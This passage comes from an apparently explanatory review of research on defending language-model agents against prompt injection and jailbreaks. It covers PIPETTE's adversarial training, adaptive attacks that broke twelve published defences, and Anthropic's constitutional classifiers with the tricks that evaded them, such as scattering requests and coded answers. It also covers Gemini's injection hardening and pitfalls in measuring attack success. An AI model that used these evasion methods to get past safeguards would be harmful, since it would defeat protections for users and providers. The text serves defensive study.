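They trained each defender in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to imitate actions it took on clean data, as in StruQ. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act and gives it the reward *r*<sub>def</sub>. The team then tested the defenders on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different collection, using three attacks that did not appear in training: TAP, the genetic search and ChatInject, a ready-made attack that imitates chat formatting.

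The table also includes the attacker from PIPETTE, the team's own method. "Tasks broken" is the share of training tasks on which the attacker succeeded at least once, and worst-case ASR is the highest attack success rate among the three test attacks. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for reinforcement learning and the second for supervised fine-tuning. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2%.

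| Model | Attacker | Tasks broken (%) | Injections collected | Worst-case ASR (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39 | 4,282 | 27.5 / 15.0 | 54.6 / 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75 | 7,132 | 47.5 / 12.5 | 60.8 / 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54 | 8,299 | 20.0 / 2.5 | 59.8 / 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18 | 1,671 | 25.0 / 15.0 | 29.9 / 15.5 |
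| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32 | 1,783 | 27.5 / 20.0 | 25.8 / 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 41.07 | 2,112 | 10.0 / 5.0 | 35.1 / 29.9 |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but the defender trained on PISmith's injections by reinforcement learning was much weaker, with a worst-case ASR of 47.5% compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that these rates correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. The other three comparisons between the two attackers differed by only one or two tasks, and one favoured PISmith. So a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a better defender, but 40 tasks are too few to show that it usually produces a worse one.

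The team chose these tasks because ready-made attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on a random selection of tasks.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues attribute the weak defenders partly to mode collapse. An ordinary attack reward is as high for the thousandth use of a trick as for the first. If a familiar trick works 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one works 20%, the attacker gets more reward by always using the familiar one, even though the defender would learn more from seeing both.

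PISmith and RL-Hammer already try to make attacks more varied, but both reward variety in wording. PISmith rewards less predictable token choices and reduces this reward once attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer can reward injections whose text differs from others in the group. RL-Hammer reports that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same trick.

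PIPETTE measures differences in strategy. A language model first describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One strategy, for example, is to claim that the user's task is already complete. An embedding model converts the descriptions into vectors, and the program looks for a dictionary of 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them:

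$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \frac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

The columns of *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and Γ contains the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term is small when the combinations of strategies closely match the descriptions. The second term penalises large amounts, so most entries in Γ become zero and each description uses only a few strategies.

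For a new injection, the program finds the strategies in the dictionary that match it best. Another language model then rates how completely they explain the injection, on a scale that the program converts to a score *E* between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, the coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=a\,(1-E)$$

A successful injection that repeats a familiar trick might have an *E* of 0.9 and earn a reward of 0.1, while one with a mostly new strategy might have an *E* of 0.25 and earn 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect this reward by writing nonsense. The attacker also still receives the ordinary reward for success.

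The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, because with a fixed dictionary the attacker could find one new trick and repeat it for the rest of training. Each rebuild adds descriptions of new injections with an *E* below 0.5. It also keeps the earlier descriptions, because dropping them would let the attacker return to old tricks.

One test for mode collapse measured how well the strategies each attacker had discovered explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

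The defenders trained on PIPETTE's injections also had the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. PIPETTE collected more injections, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the result on Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's collection was 86% as large but the defender trained on it had more than twice the worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning. The evidence that wider coverage is the cause is still indirect, because the attackers also sampled their injections differently. Nobody has compared the ratings from the model that rates the strategies with human judgements, and He and colleagues do not claim that poor coverage is the only cause.

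### Keeping the agent useful

Training on better attacks still made the agent less useful. Even with PIPETTE's injections, supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's completion of ordinary tasks by about ten percentage points, and with RL-Hammer's the reduction was more than twice as large. This type of training shows the agent a correct sequence of actions but gives it no feedback on its own mistakes. The agent may learn to stop whenever a document contains a sentence phrased as a command, even a harmless one.

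Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own actions, and it generally preserved more of the agent's usefulness. But *r*<sub>def</sub> is a single score for a whole attempt, which may include many tool calls, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. For example, an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets zero, and so does one that sends money to the attacker.

PIPETTE adds two forms of guidance. The agent first learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's task. A language model judges whether the agent's reasoning includes these checks, and the agent earns a reward if it does.

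The other addition scores individual tokens. The training program knows which text is the injection, so it can show the model the same situation with one of two extra instructions. Instruction *z*⁺ tells the model to ignore the injection, and *z*⁻ tells it to obey. For each token *y*<sub>j</sub> that the agent wrote without either instruction, the program computes

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{p_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}$$

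where *H* is everything the agent has received and done so far. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with *z*⁺ and 0.1 with *z*⁻, its score is 1.79. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.79. A word that is equally likely in both cases scores zero. Comparing two similarly formatted instructions keeps the score from depending mainly on their format.

The program subtracts the average token score from each token's score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the score for the whole attempt. Suppose a failed attempt has an overall score of −0.7 and the average token score is zero. A token that served the user's task and scored 1.8 gets −0.52, while one that served the injection and scored −1.8 gets −0.88, so training discourages both but discourages the second more.

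The team added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, always using PIPETTE's injections. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ChatInject success | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Reward for the whole attempt | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| With the two checks | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4 | 58.1 | 65.0 |

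The reward for the whole attempt was enough to stop most attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack. The token scores improved its performance on ordinary tasks, but only by four tasks out of 97, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the checks.

The checks require the agent to write some extra reasoning, but this changed Qwen3-4B's running time by only −0.5 to +0.6 seconds per task, depending on the type of task.

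### How well the complete method worked

He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with earlier trained defences on the 40 difficult tasks, and the table gives percentages. SecOPD trains an agent to act as a teacher model would on clean data. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is already trained to prioritise trusted instructions.

| Model | Further defence training | TAP success | Genetic search success | Ordinary tasks completed |
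|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

PIPETTE gave the best protection on every model with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The improvements were clearest on the two larger models, where the undefended agents were easy to attack. PIPETTE somewhat reduced task completion under attack. Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases without the defence, but in 87.5% with PIPETTE under TAP and 90% with PIPETTE under the genetic search.

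These attacks used a small attacker model with four billion weights and stopped after about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger attacker might do better. PIPETTE also trains its attacker only against the original model, so any weakness that the defensive training introduces would be missing from the training data.

Retraining the attacker against the improved defender could uncover remaining weaknesses, but the attacker may succeed too rarely to learn. If it writes six injections for each task and nearly always fails with all six, GRPO has almost no successes to reinforce. Wallace and colleagues instead expect more robust GPT models to provide a better learning signal for stronger attackers. Training the attacker against several defenders of different strengths, including some it can still break, might reconcile the two views.

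## Do trained defences hold up better than filters when attackers adapt?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence a system uses or changes methods in response to it. Comparing trained defences with filters requires adaptive attacks, because developers can train either to stop a fixed list of known attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Each automated attack repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how the defended system responds, and uses the best inputs so far to propose better ones. One trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, another has a language model search for better wordings, and a third follows gradients. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

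For each defence, the team chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. It set no tight limit on computation because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. It also checked the successful attacks by hand. The table gives the highest success rate among the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
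| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95 |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98 |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100 |
| Training | StruQ | 100 |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96 |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90 |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95 |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden test. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The attackers evaded detection every time and made the protected model do their task instead, with over 80% accuracy.

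The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. On AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks also used to test PIPETTE, 2% of the ready-made attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but 96% of the adaptive ones did.

The trained defences did no better than the filters, and PIGuard, a filter, had the lowest attack success rate. But Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because they kept each defence's original type of test. Even Meta-SecAlign and PIGuard, which both faced the search attack on AgentDojo, protected different models. The filters also rejected more harmless material than the other defences. However, the attackers received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide.

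The study also did not test the strongest training methods available. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train on attacks prepared in advance, and circuit breakers train on harmful text without attacks. None of them recomputes attacks against the model's current weights during training, which R2D2, CAT and MIXAT do. Nasr and colleagues make this distinction too, noting that in computer vision, only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. Their results are therefore strong evidence against training on fixed attacks, but they don't show how well methods that recompute attacks would do.

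Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together broke every case. The contestants' result pools the work of hundreds of people, so a single attacker would do worse. Still, a defence that resists a good automated attack can be broken by people.

### The best case for added layers

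At least three of the four filters in that study were small classifiers. Anthropic uses much larger ones to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers list harmful and permitted kinds of content in a "constitution" and generate training examples from it. They can cover a new threat by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

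Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report that participants spent about 3,700 hours looking for one and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four participants obtained harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak.

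*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of this protection added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Further tests found that attackers could get around it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. Such tricks often made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under another.

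The successor therefore reads each answer together with the question. It saves computation by working in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple linear classifier, reads Claude's internal activations during every exchange. Claude has already computed these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of real traffic, this happened to about 5.5% of exchanges.

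For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

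| Design | Computation (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

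If the first design still added 23% to the cost of running Claude, the last would add less than 1%. A trained defence therefore loses much of its advantage in running cost.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last design in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

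Davies and colleagues later broke the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fully automated attack. The attack took months to develop and required hundreds of thousands of queries, which set off many alarms that a provider could notice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on three Claude models. The attack evaded the latest deployed classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

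Claude's own refusals were a smaller obstacle, which Davies and colleagues got past with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They put their effort into the classifiers. They note that human attackers have routinely beaten models' safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers. This is some of the best evidence for added layers, although it doesn't test adversarial fine-tuning. The classifiers also have a narrower task than a model trained to resist every kind of harmful request. They cover only a few dangerous subjects, which makes it easier to be strict without refusing much ordinary traffic.

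### Training Gemini against prompt injection

Google DeepMind tested adversarial fine-tuning on a widely used commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the team prepared training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. It created varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
2. It used automated attacks to generate thousands of injections that made the model leak this information.
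3. It produced answers that completed the user's request and ignored the injection, and used another model to remove any that still obeyed the attacker.

The team fine-tuned Gemini on these examples, then continued its adversarial training with reinforcement learning. It then ran new attacks against the finished model. TAP and Actor Critic generate injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for Gemini 2.0, which had no such defence, and Gemini 2.5.

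| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The report gives an average reduction of about 47 percentage points, but the reduction varied widely between attacks. Gemini 2.5 resisted random tokens very well, even with the unfamiliar tool, but TAP still nearly always succeeded with that tool. Creating the successful calendar injection against Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

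Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team says it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if it had used only these attacks.

The two models also differ in ways other than this training. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made ordinary-language attacks harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better. The training may therefore have helped more than the table shows, but confirming that would require testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without it. The training caused no noticeable loss of usefulness, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking of chatbots.

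The team also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adapted attack was at least as successful as the original. In the other eight it was less successful, probably because the defence gave the attack's search misleading feedback without making the model secure.

One of the most effective additions was a sentence after the retrieved text warning the model not to reveal private information. Adaptive TAP attacks with the calendar tool succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Gemini 2.5 with the warning did best, but the warning provided most of the protection.

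That result may not carry over to other systems. The team thinks the warning is probably too specific to this simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. The warning could also stop an agent from sharing information its user wants shared. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which also rely on added instructions, failed almost completely in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Google DeepMind concludes that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends protection at every level of a system. CaMeL, for example, is a system design that treats the model as an untrusted component. Adding layers helps less when the same injections get past all of them. Suppose half of all injections succeed against the model and a fifth get past a filter. If the failures are independent, 10% of injections get past both. But an adaptive attacker can search for injections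 that defeat both layers, and Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks still worked against several filters combined. A layer that limits what the agent can do may help more than another classifier, because a misleading sentence alone can't remove the limit.

### Does more computation favour the defender?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares how much attackers and defenders gain from using more computation. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, first released the study in 2024, and its latest version was a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

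The team tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). For most tests, it turned them into classifiers with two possible answers, for tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. This let it compare very small and fairly large models without relying on a judge to score their answers. The team counted only cases that a model had answered correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes didn't look like a lack of robustness.

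Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

The team then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they computed 200 attacks against the current model and added them to a pool from which they drew the training examples. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become robust, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

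To compare the two sides, the team measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly on a line. If *D* is the computation spent on training, *A* the computation the attacker needs, and *s* the slope of the line, then

$$A = kD^{\,s}$$

where *k* is a constant for each model. If *s* is 1, the attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. The measured slopes were all below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their spending, the attacker therefore gains.

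As models grew, the balance shifted in the defender's favour. If this trend continued beyond the sizes tested, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than training it to resist. That advantage would matter less if attackers changed methods. Training against GCG suffixes also protected models against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. Larger models resisted better when the attack text moved to just before the end of the prompt, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning.

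The slopes may differ for chatbots or for other training methods. The study used GCG for training, and the team notes that using attacks on a model's internal representations that need less compute could help the defender.

A comparison of seven chat models also found no clear effect of size. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but the *p*-value was 0.12. With seven models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.78 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The models also came from five developers with different safety training, so the study cannot show whether size has an effect.

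Newer models aren't always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that two kinds of attack succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.72% on its predecessor, Fable 5, though the attacker models differed between the two versions.

### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

None of these studies ran the same adaptive attacks on both a strong classifier and a model trained with constantly updated attacks. Readers therefore have to compare results from separate papers, and differences in how the papers measure success can be larger than the differences between defences.

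The choice of judge alone can make two models' attack success rates differ. Niloy and Rahaman first used a simple program that counted a response as harmful unless it was very short or contained a known refusal phrase. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The program recognised phrases such as "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and Llama 3.1 often used a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 responses it counted as harmful were refusals. With a language model as the judge, the two rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

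How strictly success is judged can also change which model looks safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used five language models to judge each apparent success. When one vote was enough to count an attack as successful, the success rate was 10.39% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. When at least four judges had to agree, the order reversed, with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

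Adversarial training may make this problem worse because it can change how a model writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A trained model could therefore seem safer partly because the judge misses more of its harmful answers. When a judge labels harmless responses as harmful, the error is easier to correct if people check a sample of the responses it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported attack success rate by the share of flagged responses that are harmful, so a reported rate of 60% becomes 30% if that share is half.

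Attack budgets differ just as much. He and colleagues ran TAP separately on each task against PIPETTE, allowing about 250 attempts per task. Google DeepMind used 2,160 queries to look for an injection that would work against Gemini 2.5 in many conversations. TAP's success rate was 2.5% against PIPETTE and 94.6% against Gemini, but this difference is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

Small technical choices also affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the chat template, token filter and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system message, the hidden instructions that usually precede a conversation.

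Many tests also use too few prompts to detect moderate differences. If an attack has a true success rate *p* and a test uses *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the standard error of its success rate is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 20 successes in 40 prompts, a common sample size in research on adversarial fine-tuning, the interval runs from about 34% to 66%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts, which is slow when each prompt needs a long attack.

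More test requests don't help if they resemble the training requests too closely. Beyer and colleagues warn that an adversarially trained model looks more robust when both sets come from the same collection or similar ones. They recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, and regular releases of test requests that no developer has seen. Filters need the same precaution, since a classifier can also learn patterns specific to one collection.
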